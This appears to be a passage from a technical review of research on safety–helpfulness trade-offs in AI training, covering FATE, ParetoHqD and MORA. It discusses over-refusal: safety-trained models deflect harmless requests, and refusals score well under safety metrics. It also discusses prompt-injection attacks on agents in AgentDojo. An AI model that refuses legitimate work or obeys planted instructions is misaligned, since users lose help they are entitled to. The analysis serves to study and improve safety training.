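| Imitation of the failures themselves | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.750 | 0.125 |

A baseline that chose repairs at random lowered attack success from 0.812 to 0.642, which is 63% of the full method's improvement, and achieved about two thirds of its reduction in harmful compliance. So most of the safety gain came from asking the model to correct its own failures and training on the result. Careful selection mattered more for usefulness, since random choice achieved only about half of the gain in task success.

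The security-only version is the most relevant to the choice of training targets. Its attack success was nearly the same as full FATE's, but its task success under attack was only 0.286, compared with 0.392 for full FATE. One would expect this if the most secure repairs were often refusals. But the paper doesn't report broad refusal for this version, so the agent may have failed at the tasks in some other way. The security-only version also used a safety-only reward in reinforcement learning, so the choice of repairs wasn't the only difference from full FATE.

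Removing the over-refusal objective lowered task success by 0.090, compared with 0.060 for removing front selection. Attack success rose more when front selection was removed (0.046) than when the over-refusal objective was removed (0.018). What the verifier measures may therefore matter at least as much to usefulness as the rule that combines the measurements. This is plausible because refusals can easily score well when nothing counts against them.

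The front-selection result is harder to use because the paper doesn't explain what replaced the front. FATE might have picked at random from the repairs that met the thresholds, ranked all eight repairs by a weighted score, or trained on every repair that passed. Each would test something different. If it picked at random, for example, the result shows only that choosing by score works better than choosing at random.

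The table also has no error bars, so small differences in it call for caution. Nearly all of the paper's harmful-compliance rates match multiples of 1/64, after rounding. If the test had 64 harmful requests, the gap between 0.125 and 0.141 would be one request.

### Moving the thresholds and weights

Yin and colleagues also varied FATE's settings:

| Setting | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance | Valid refusal |
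|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 | 0.812 |
| Loose thresholds | 0.586 | 0.421 | 0.203 | 0.750 |
| Strict thresholds | 0.518 | 0.334 | 0.109 | 0.844 |
| Equal weights | 0.552 | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.797 |
| More weight on security | 0.526 | 0.334 | 0.109 | 0.828 |
| More weight on utility | 0.578 | 0.438 | 0.172 | 0.766 |
| More weight on trajectory control | 0.548 | 0.386 | 0.141 | 0.797 |

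When FATE's minimum thresholds were raised, task success under attack fell from 0.392 to 0.334, and attack success fell too. This is odd because none of the thresholds applies to security, and raising them should give the agent more useful examples to learn from. Both drops are what one would expect from raising a security threshold.

Attack success probably fell because a higher minimum for trajectory control would remove more repairs with unauthorised actions. Yin and colleagues suggest that task success fell because strict thresholds leave less varied training data. The thresholds may instead have changed the mix of tasks. Because the utility minimum is lower for harmful requests, stricter minimums might remove many repairs of attacked tasks but leave most refusals of harmful requests, so refusals would make up a larger share of the training data. The rise in valid refusals fits this explanation,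 but the paper gives neither the stricter values nor the mix of selected repairs.

Putting extra weight on utility produced the highest task success of any version of this model, 0.438, but let more attacks through. Putting extra weight on security reduced both task success and successful attacks, with almost the same results as strict thresholds. FATE therefore improves on the untrained model in both task success and security, but a developer still has to trade one against the other when choosing settings.

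The equal-weights version had a task success of 0.376, compared with 0.286 for selection by security alone. Both had the same attack success (0.552) and harmful compliance (0.141), so in this comparison, taking account of the other scores did not reduce measured safety.

### More repairs to choose from

The number of repairs for each failure had a larger effect than either the thresholds or the weights:

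| Repairs per failure | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.318 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.568 | 0.361 | 0.172 |
| 8 (default) | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.532 | 0.401 | 0.117 |

With one repair, FATE can only accept or reject it, and the results are close to those for random choice. Increasing the number of repairs from one to eight raised task success by 0.121, while going from eight to 16 added only 0.009 and doubled the number of repairs to write and check.

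Yin and colleagues ran a similar test of the verifier budget, the number of times FATE can call the verifier. Doubling the budget gave the same results as using 16 repairs. Cutting it to a quarter gave 0.621 for attack success, 0.281 for task success, 0.281 for harmful compliance and 0.625 for valid refusal, exactly the same as with no rescoring. A quarter of the usual checks should still be better than none, so both rows may come from the same run, or one may be a copying error.

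Repairs from a stronger model were also less effective than the agent's own, with an attack success of 0.568 and a task success of 0.344. This supports FATE's practice of having each model repair its own failures, but the paper doesn't name the stronger model, and a different one might have done better.

### Judging trajectories on ATBench

The remaining benchmark, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), instead tests how well models judge finished trajectories. It contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories. A model must tell them apart and, for the unsafe ones, identify the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. Li and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent itself behaves unsafely.

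Yin and colleagues used no ATBench trajectories in training. The FATE-trained Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 79.5 on the benchmark. F1 combines the share of unsafe trajectories a model catches with how often its warnings are right. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7, and AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, a small model trained as a safety judge, scored 71.1. It is surprising that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to repair its own mistakes outscored GPT-5.4 at judging other agents.

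The paper gives no ATBench score for Qwen3-8B before training, so readers can't tell how much FATE contributed. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Given the benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe trajectories, the stated precision of 80.5% and recall of 78.6% imply an accuracy of about 79.9%, but the paper reports 77.8%. Yin and colleagues' project page puts the F1 improvement over AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B at 6.5 points, but the scores in its table differ by 8.4.

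Even a correct score would be weak evidence of safe behaviour, because an agent might recognise a planted instruction in another agent's trajectory and still obey one in its own.

### Why the starting figures look so bad

Other researchers have found Qwen3 models much harder to attack on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested Qwen3-8B without any defence:

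| Measure | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 21.0% | 81.2% |
| Task success under attack | 25.9% | 13.2% |
| Task success without attack | 42.7% | 74.2% |

Mao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 13.4% for an updated version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 83.8% for Qwen3-4B in Yin and colleagues' results. The model versions, attacks and tasks may all differ. Yin and colleagues divide their AgentDojo results into email, banking, travel, calendar and workspace. These categories don't match the benchmark's four environments and omit Slack.

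They may also have counted successful attacks differently. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable models tended to be harder to attack, and suggested this was because they often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions. But in the FATE tests, attacks on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded 88.4% of the time. That would make more sense if the tests counted an attempt to obey the attacker as a success.

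None of this invalidates the comparisons within the paper, provided that every version was given the same test. But a method with a lower figure than FATE's 54.0% in another study isn't necessarily better, and the large fall from 81.2% doesn't show how much FATE would help an agent that started at 21%.

### When the verifier is wrong

Yin and colleagues warn that if the verifier misses subtle unsafe behaviour, the agent will train on it. AgentDojo's fixed checks avoid some of a model judge's errors but have other faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that in some tasks the planted instruction replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount due on a bill, so no agent could complete them. One check requires a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and then an extra one fails. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these faults,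 GPT-4o's task success under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

Such errors would affect both training and testing in FATE. If a task is impossible, no honest repair can reach the utility minimum, and the failure contributes nothing to training. If a check is too strict, FATE discards a good repair, and the agent loses points for the same behaviour in the final test. The paper doesn't mention using the corrected version.

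### The missing comparison

The experiments don't compare FATE directly with a tuned weighted score. Such a comparison would give both methods the same repairs and the same four scores, try several sets of weights, and train one agent on the repairs FATE selects and another on those with the highest weighted scores. Selection by security alone is a poor substitute for the weighted score because it ignores the other three scores.

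The later paper *CorrGRPO* (2026) introduces a version of GRPO for several rewards. On a different set of AgentDojo tasks, it reports that ordinary GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's task success under attack from 14.6% to 66.9% and cut attack success from 3.9% to zero. The new version reached 84.4% task success, with 1.5% attack success. In Mao and colleagues' study, by contrast, ordinary GRPO made one model much less useful. Training on combined rewards can evidently go very well or very badly, so only a comparison under the same conditions would show how much FATE's extra steps help.

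No independent replication of FATE seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve, from September, used the same two benchmarks but wasn't compared with FATE. On the updated Qwen3-4B, it lowered attack success from 13.4% to 2.4% and raised task success under attack from 35.9% to 52.1%. The newer Qwen3.5-4B complied with far fewer harmful requests after training, but its score on AgentHarm's benign tasks fell from 83.1 to 71.3. In November, *AgentDoG2* (2026) described a related method that finds the point just before an agent's unsafe decision and writes a corrected trajectory from there. Unlike FATE, it creates these trajectories without running them in an environment.

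No one has published a test of FATE on a frontier model. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters. FATE trains on failures, and stronger models may produce few of them on AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, even with no defence. A developer working with such a model would first need stronger attacks to produce enough failures for training.

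## When the candidates limit the choice: ParetoHqD and MORA

When a pool contains no acceptable repair, FATE naturally trains on nothing. Many other selection rules return the best available candidate, so if every safe candidate is a refusal, the training target will be either a refusal or something unsafe. ParetoHqD searches a large existing dataset for better candidates, while MORA rewrites the prompts to make better responses possible.

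### A preference as a direction

*ParetoHqD* trains a separate model for each balance of safety and helpfulness that a developer might want. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to choosing its training data by weighted score because this can't select responses where the Pareto front curves inward, and because very different responses can get the same score. With equal weights, a response scoring 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.7, and so does one scoring 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. They argue that training on a mixture of the two teaches the model conflicting habits.

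Their alternative turns the preference into a direction on the graph of safety against helpfulness. The direction starts at an ideal point, which combines the highest safety score in the dataset with the highest helpfulness score, even if no single response has both. It then runs through a compromise point:

compromise point = lowest scores + preference × (highest scores − lowest scores)

The calculation treats each score separately. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a preference of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness puts the compromise point at (0.7, 0.3). The line from (1, 1) through that point gives up 0.3 of safety for every 0.7 of helpfulness. The responses closest to this line best match the preference.

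Applied to the shopkeeper's candidate pool, the rule picks these responses:

| Preference for safety | Closest response | Closest if the pool lacks the careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Full unsafe answer | Full unsafe answer |
| 0.3 | Careful partial answer | Full unsafe answer |
| 0.5 | Careful partial answer | Refusal with alternatives |
| 0.7 | Careful partial answer | Refusal with alternatives |
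| 0.9 | Refusal with alternatives | Refusal with alternatives |

The careful partial answer is closest to the line for any safety preference between about 0.15 and 0.82. A weighted score selects it over a narrower range, from 0.22 to 0.71. If the candidates don't include it, even a developer who wants an equal balance gets a refusal, because the rule takes whichever candidate is closest to the line, however far away it is.

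### The front of a whole dataset

Gu and colleagues applied this rule to HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The data provided about 160,000 prompts with responses. Two small reward models scored every response, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness.

ParetoHqD then finds the Pareto front of the entire dataset. If the front has too few responses, it keeps them, finds the front of the remaining responses, and repeats until it has enough. For 11 preferences, the first stage needs at least 550 responses. For each preference, it trains on the 100 responses closest to the line, so neighbouring preferences can share examples.

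ParetoHqD compares each response with responses to every other prompt, whereas the other methods in this reference compare responses to the same prompt. A good answer to a question about pancakes might score 0.95 for both safety and helpfulness, and it would dominate the careful answer to the shopkeeper. ParetoHqD therefore selects prompts as well as responses, and it probably favours prompts that are easy to answer well. Reward models of this kind usually learn from comparisons between responses to one prompt, so their scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable.

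### Two stages of fine-tuning

In the first stage, each model learns to imitate its 100 responses. Each starts from Llama 2 7B and trains for 200 steps of eight examples, so it goes through every example about 16 times. With so much repetition, a model may memorise its examples instead of learning the general pattern.

The second stage is meant to counter this with new responses from three of the first-stage models, the ones trained for safety alone, for helpfulness alone and for an equal balance of the two. Each model responds to 10,000 prompts from the dataset. ParetoHqD finds the top fronts within each model's output, selects the 50 responses closest to each preference's line, and trains that preference's model on them.

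A model gets its new examples from whichever of the three matches its strongest preference. A developer who wants 0.6 safety and 0.4 helpfulness therefore gets examples written by the safety-only model. Five of the 11 preferences use that model, and only an even 0.5 and 0.5 split uses the balanced one. If the safety-only model mostly deflects questions, models that were supposed to be moderately helpful can learn to deflect them too.

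### Better scores than the baselines

Gu and colleagues compared ParetoHqD with five methods that use weighted sums in different ways. They plotted each trained model's average harmlessness and helpfulness rewards on 2,000 test prompts, and ParetoHqD's models formed the best front. Hypervolume summarises such a plot as the area that a set of models dominates, so a higher hypervolume means the models score better or cover a wider range of trade-offs.

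| Method | How it combines the goals | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Reinforcement learning on a weighted reward | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | Averages the parameters of separately trained models | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| MOD | Combines separate models' predictions for each word | 0.355 | 49.7% |
| MODPO | A version of DPO with weights | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| RiC | Puts the desired scores in the prompt | 0.633 | 41.9% |
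| ParetoHqD | Imitates responses near the preference line | 0.753 | 7.0% |

ParetoHqD also used the fewest GPU hours, about 56 compared with 132 for RiC, but it leaves the developer with 11 separate models to store.

The comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests. MORLHF and MODPO took so much compute to train that Gu and colleagues used only five preferences for them instead of 11, which tends to lower their hypervolume. The reward models that selected ParetoHqD's training data also scored the results, so a response that exploited their quirks would do well in both selection and scoring. The baselines also look weak. A response counted as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. Four of the five baselines collapsed in more than 30% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the original Llama 2 model.

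In their most useful test, Gu and colleagues replaced the preference line with a weighted score and kept the rest of the first stage the same. Collapse was almost unchanged, at 6.7% with the weighted score and 6.1% with the line. Training on a small set of high-scoring examples therefore seems to have prevented most of the collapse, and the shape of the selection rule seems to have had little effect on it.

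The line produced a wider range of models than the weighted score. Although the front of the full dataset has no dent, the weighted score chose many of the same examples for different preferences, so its models were similar. Gu and colleagues then built a subset whose front has a dent. As the geometry predicts, the line picked responses along the dent and the weighted score picked none of them.

### When the safe end is a refusal

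None of this improves the responses in the dataset. At the safe end of the front, ParetoHqD trains on the responses that the harmlessness model scores highest. These are likely to be refusals of some form, because the dataset has few examples of skilful replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues considered collecting more data of the same kind to fill the gap. They pointed out that if a refusal counts as the least harmful response, it is probably "very easy to learn, and hard to improve on".

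In sample responses from Gu and colleagues' appendix, the safety-only model avoided engaging with two messages that weren't dangerous. When a user wanted pranks to play with a pen, it apologized and listed joke websites. When another complained that people with many children are selfish, it said it didn't want to say anything offensive and gave links about population growth. The model trained for an equal balance engaged with both messages, although its prank didn't involve a pen.

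These are better than bare refusals, and sometimes a deflection is the right response. When a user thanked the assistant for help with stealing credit card details, the model trained with a safety preference of 0.7 declined to help further, suggested a different career, and provided links for job seekers. But a deflection is much less useful to someone asking for a harmless prank.

A handful of examples is too few to tell how often this happens, and the collapse measure wouldn't detect it. The four-word reply "I can't answer that" would count as collapsed, but a longer refusal with three links would not. A minimum helpfulness score would keep such responses out of the training set. If the safe end contained nothing else, the developer would have an empty set, which can also happen with FATE.

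### More samples from the same prompt

A developer short of good candidates could ask the model for more. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, tested this with 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt, using ordinary requests from one dataset and harmful requests from another. The classifier Llama Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a language model rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

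On the harmful requests, the model's responses were usually safe, but more than 30% of them got the lowest helpfulness score. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 didn't improve the distribution of scores. On the ordinary requests, the share of responses scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits the scores a model can reach.

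Their chart is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a model writes every response independently, the share at each score should be about the same in a batch of 64 as in a batch of 16. Extra samples improve the best response in the pool without improving the average. Suppose 2% of responses to a prompt are both safe and helpful. A pool of 16 has about a 28% chance of including at least one, and a pool of 64 has about a 73% chance.

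Training on the best candidates is a fairer test, because a larger pool should provide better ones. Huang and colleagues built DPO pairs from each pool, choosing the safe response with the highest reward. They then measured how often the trained model gave harmless responses, and how often it beat a reference model for helpfulness:

| Samples per prompt | Harmless, both goals together | Helpfulness wins, both goals together | Harmless, one goal after the other | Helpfulness wins, one goal after the other |
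|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.5% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 53.0% | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 54.3% | 97.5% | 46.4% |

Extra samples made no difference when the model trained on both goals together. When it trained on one goal after the other, the helpfulness win rate was seven points higher with 64 samples than with 16, though it was lowest with 32. The results don't show a steady benefit from more samples, but they don't quite rule one out.

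Prompts do seem to limit scores in other fields. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) studied image generators, with 50 images per prompt from each method, and reports that the range of attainable scores differed from prompt to prompt.

For harmful requests, much of the limit comes from the scoring instructions. The judge was told to rate how fully a response did what the user asked, and not to lower the score because the content was illegal or dangerous. By that standard, a complete guide to making a bomb should get a 5 and a refusal should get a 1. A response that is both safe and highly rated is therefore close to impossible by definition, however many samples are drawn. By contrast, going from one repair to eight helped a great deal in FATE's tests, where the attacked tasks always included something legitimate to do.

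### Merging two requests

Huang and colleagues propose MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation) as a remedy. It adds a legitimate part to a harmful prompt so that a safe response can also be helpful.

MORA first selects harmful prompts on which the model's responses average less than 3.5 for helpfulness. It pairs each one with a random ordinary request, and a language model merges the two into a single message. In one example, the harmful prompt comes from a user who wants a legally parked car towed because it occupies a convenient space. The ordinary request is about which distorted patterns of thinking people learn to recognise in cognitive behavioural therapy. In one merged version, the user complains about the car, asks how to get it towed illegally, then writes "Anyway" and asks the therapy question.

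The language model writes four such variants. Its instructions require two separate requests in one natural message, in either order, and rule out familiar jailbreak tricks such as role-play. The model being trained then responds to each variant eight times. Llama Guard labels the responses, and a reward model scores them.

In its general form, MORA sets a passing standard for each goal and keeps a variant only if its responses meet the standards for all of them. In the experiments, a variant qualified if its eight responses included at least one safe and one unsafe response. MORA then picks the variant with the largest margin:

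margin = highest reward among safe responses − lowest reward among unsafe responses

The two responses in that formula become the DPO pair, with the safe one chosen and the unsafe one rejected.

Suppose a user asks the model to balance the chemical equation for burning methane and also to explain how to make a bomb. The rewards below are illustrative.

| Response | Safe? | Reward | Role in the pair |
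|---|---|---|---|
| Balances the equation, declines the rest | Yes | 8 | Chosen |
| Refuses the whole message | Yes | 1 | None |
| Balances the equation and explains the bomb | No | 9 | None |
| Skips the equation, gives a muddled account of the bomb | No | 3 | Rejected |

The margin is 8 − 3 = 5. The chosen response is good, and it declines one part of the message while answering the other, as Huang and colleagues wanted. They gave their models the same request about methane and a bomb. The original model balanced the equation and began answering the part about the bomb, while the MORA-trained model refused that part and explained the chemistry at length.

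### What MORA gained

For the main tests, Huang and colleagues created 5,856 merged examples and used them in place of the purely harmful prompts in the training data. The first comparison trained Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness together:

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
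| RSDPO-W (pairs with the widest reward gap) | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO (preferences stated in the prompt) | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA did best on both measures. The paper reports an average score of 86.67, 4.6 points ahead of the strongest baseline, but MORA's two results average 87.8. Either the lead is larger than stated or one of the figures is wrong.

In other tests, the models trained on one goal after another, with truthfulness added as a third. Across two models and two datasets, MORA beat OrthAlign, the strongest baseline overall, by an average of 11.0 points on harmlessness, 7.6 on helpfulness and 3.5 on truthfulness. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the 10,000 original safety examples and gradually added up to 5,000 merged ones. The harmless rate stayed above 97%, and the helpfulness win rate rose to about 73%. This is good evidence that the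 merged examples help, although the total amount of training data also grew.

A final comparison reversed the order of training:

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO, safety then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| MORA, safety then helpfulness | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness then safety | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| MORA, helpfulness then safety | 99.8% | 64.4% |

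MORA scored 25 to 43 points higher on harmlessness than ordinary DPO with the same training order, but only one or two points higher on helpfulness. That is a large improvement, because making a model so much safer usually makes it less helpful. There was still a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, though. Ending with safety training instead of helpfulness training lowered MORA's helpfulness by nearly nine points and raised its harmlessness by half a point. Both versions were less helpful than the model trained on helpfulness alone.

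Unlike XSTest and OR-Bench, the tests also aren't designed to catch the failure that matters most here, a model refusing harmless questions because they sound dangerous. Huang and colleagues measured helpfulness on everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests on which a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard both labelled the training responses and graded the AdvBench results, and as a safety classifier it would rate any refusal without harmful content as safe.

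### A different question

Huang and colleagues say MORA breaks the ceiling on safety and helpfulness together. This is true for the merged prompts, but only because merging changes the request. A safe response to "How do I make a bomb?" can't do what the user asked, while a safe response to the message about methane and the bomb can do half of it. The best available safe response is therefore more helpful, but the Pareto front for the original request is unchanged.

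The paper's examples support this. When asked only how to make a bomb, the MORA-trained model refuses and offers to help with chemistry experiments or homework instead. This reply is sensible, but the judge in the sampling experiment would presumably still give it a low score.

Learning to answer the acceptable part of a mixed message is still useful, because real users do ask for several things at once and an agent that reads a planted instruction faces a similar problem. The shopkeeper's question is harder because it can't be split into a harmless part and a harmful part. A good answer depends on how much detail to include, and the merged examples don't directly train a model to judge that.

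MORA's pairing rule has a further weakness. When it maximises helpfulness, the rejected response is always an unsafe one, so a safe refusal can never be rejected. In the methane example, refusing the whole message has the lowest reward of the four responses, 1, but isn't used in training. The fully unsafe answer is left out too, because its reward is too high for it to be the worst unsafe response. DPO therefore trains on neither extreme. The same happened with the average-score pairs in Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), which shows that a model won't necessarily learn from the good examples in its data.

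If the only safe responses to a variant refuse the whole message, the best of these refusals can even become the chosen response. Picking the variant with the largest margin makes this less likely, but the published rule sets no minimum margin. Maximizing safety instead, subject to a minimum standard for helpfulness, wouldn't reliably help, because the rejected response would then be the least safe of the unhelpful ones, and a refusal is usually the safest.

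In Huang and colleagues' sampling experiment, if a prompt produced no unsafe responses, the safe response with the lowest reward became the rejected one, and this could be a refusal. MORA discards those prompts. Its training data still includes ordinary helpfulness comparisons, which may discourage refusals, but the merged prompts could do so more directly. A developer could take a second pair from each pool, with the partial answer chosen over the complete refusal. Both are safe, and the partial answer is more helpful, so the pair would satisfy Pareto dominance.

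Prompts can also change in the opposite direction, towards harmless requests that look risky. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a system in which one model rewrites a prompt to sound more dangerous until a cautious model refuses it. A stronger model then checks whether the request is really harmful and, if so, sends it back for revision. Another model writes a response that answers the harmless parts directly and either avoids the risky parts or offers constructive guidance about them. Unlike MORA's prompts, these target over-refusal.

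### Changing the score instead of the prompt

The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe does not change the harmful prompt. It counts a useful alternative as indirect help, so a refusal that offers one gets a higher reward than a bare refusal.

This idea predates safe completions. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two responses when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, its earlier assistant, which tended to be evasive, lost much of its harmlessness lead over a model trained only to be helpful. The *Safe RLHF-V* grading guide goes further by giving a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it includes a meaningful next step. This mixes helpfulness into the harmlessness score, since a bare refusal harms nobody, but it stops bare refusals from occupying the safe end of the Pareto front. *ALTSTEER*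 (2026) describes a growing body of work that similarly rewards explanations and safer alternatives.

A new scoring rule can distinguish a good refusal from a bad one on any prompt, including one with no legitimate part. But it only helps if the model sometimes writes good refusals, and it doesn't give users more of what they asked for. MORA's merged prompts produce responses that contain real answers, but the model still has the same two options when a request is harmful throughout. A developer could use both methods, scoring the refusal in a response to a merged prompt for its explanation and alternatives, and the rest of the response for its answer.
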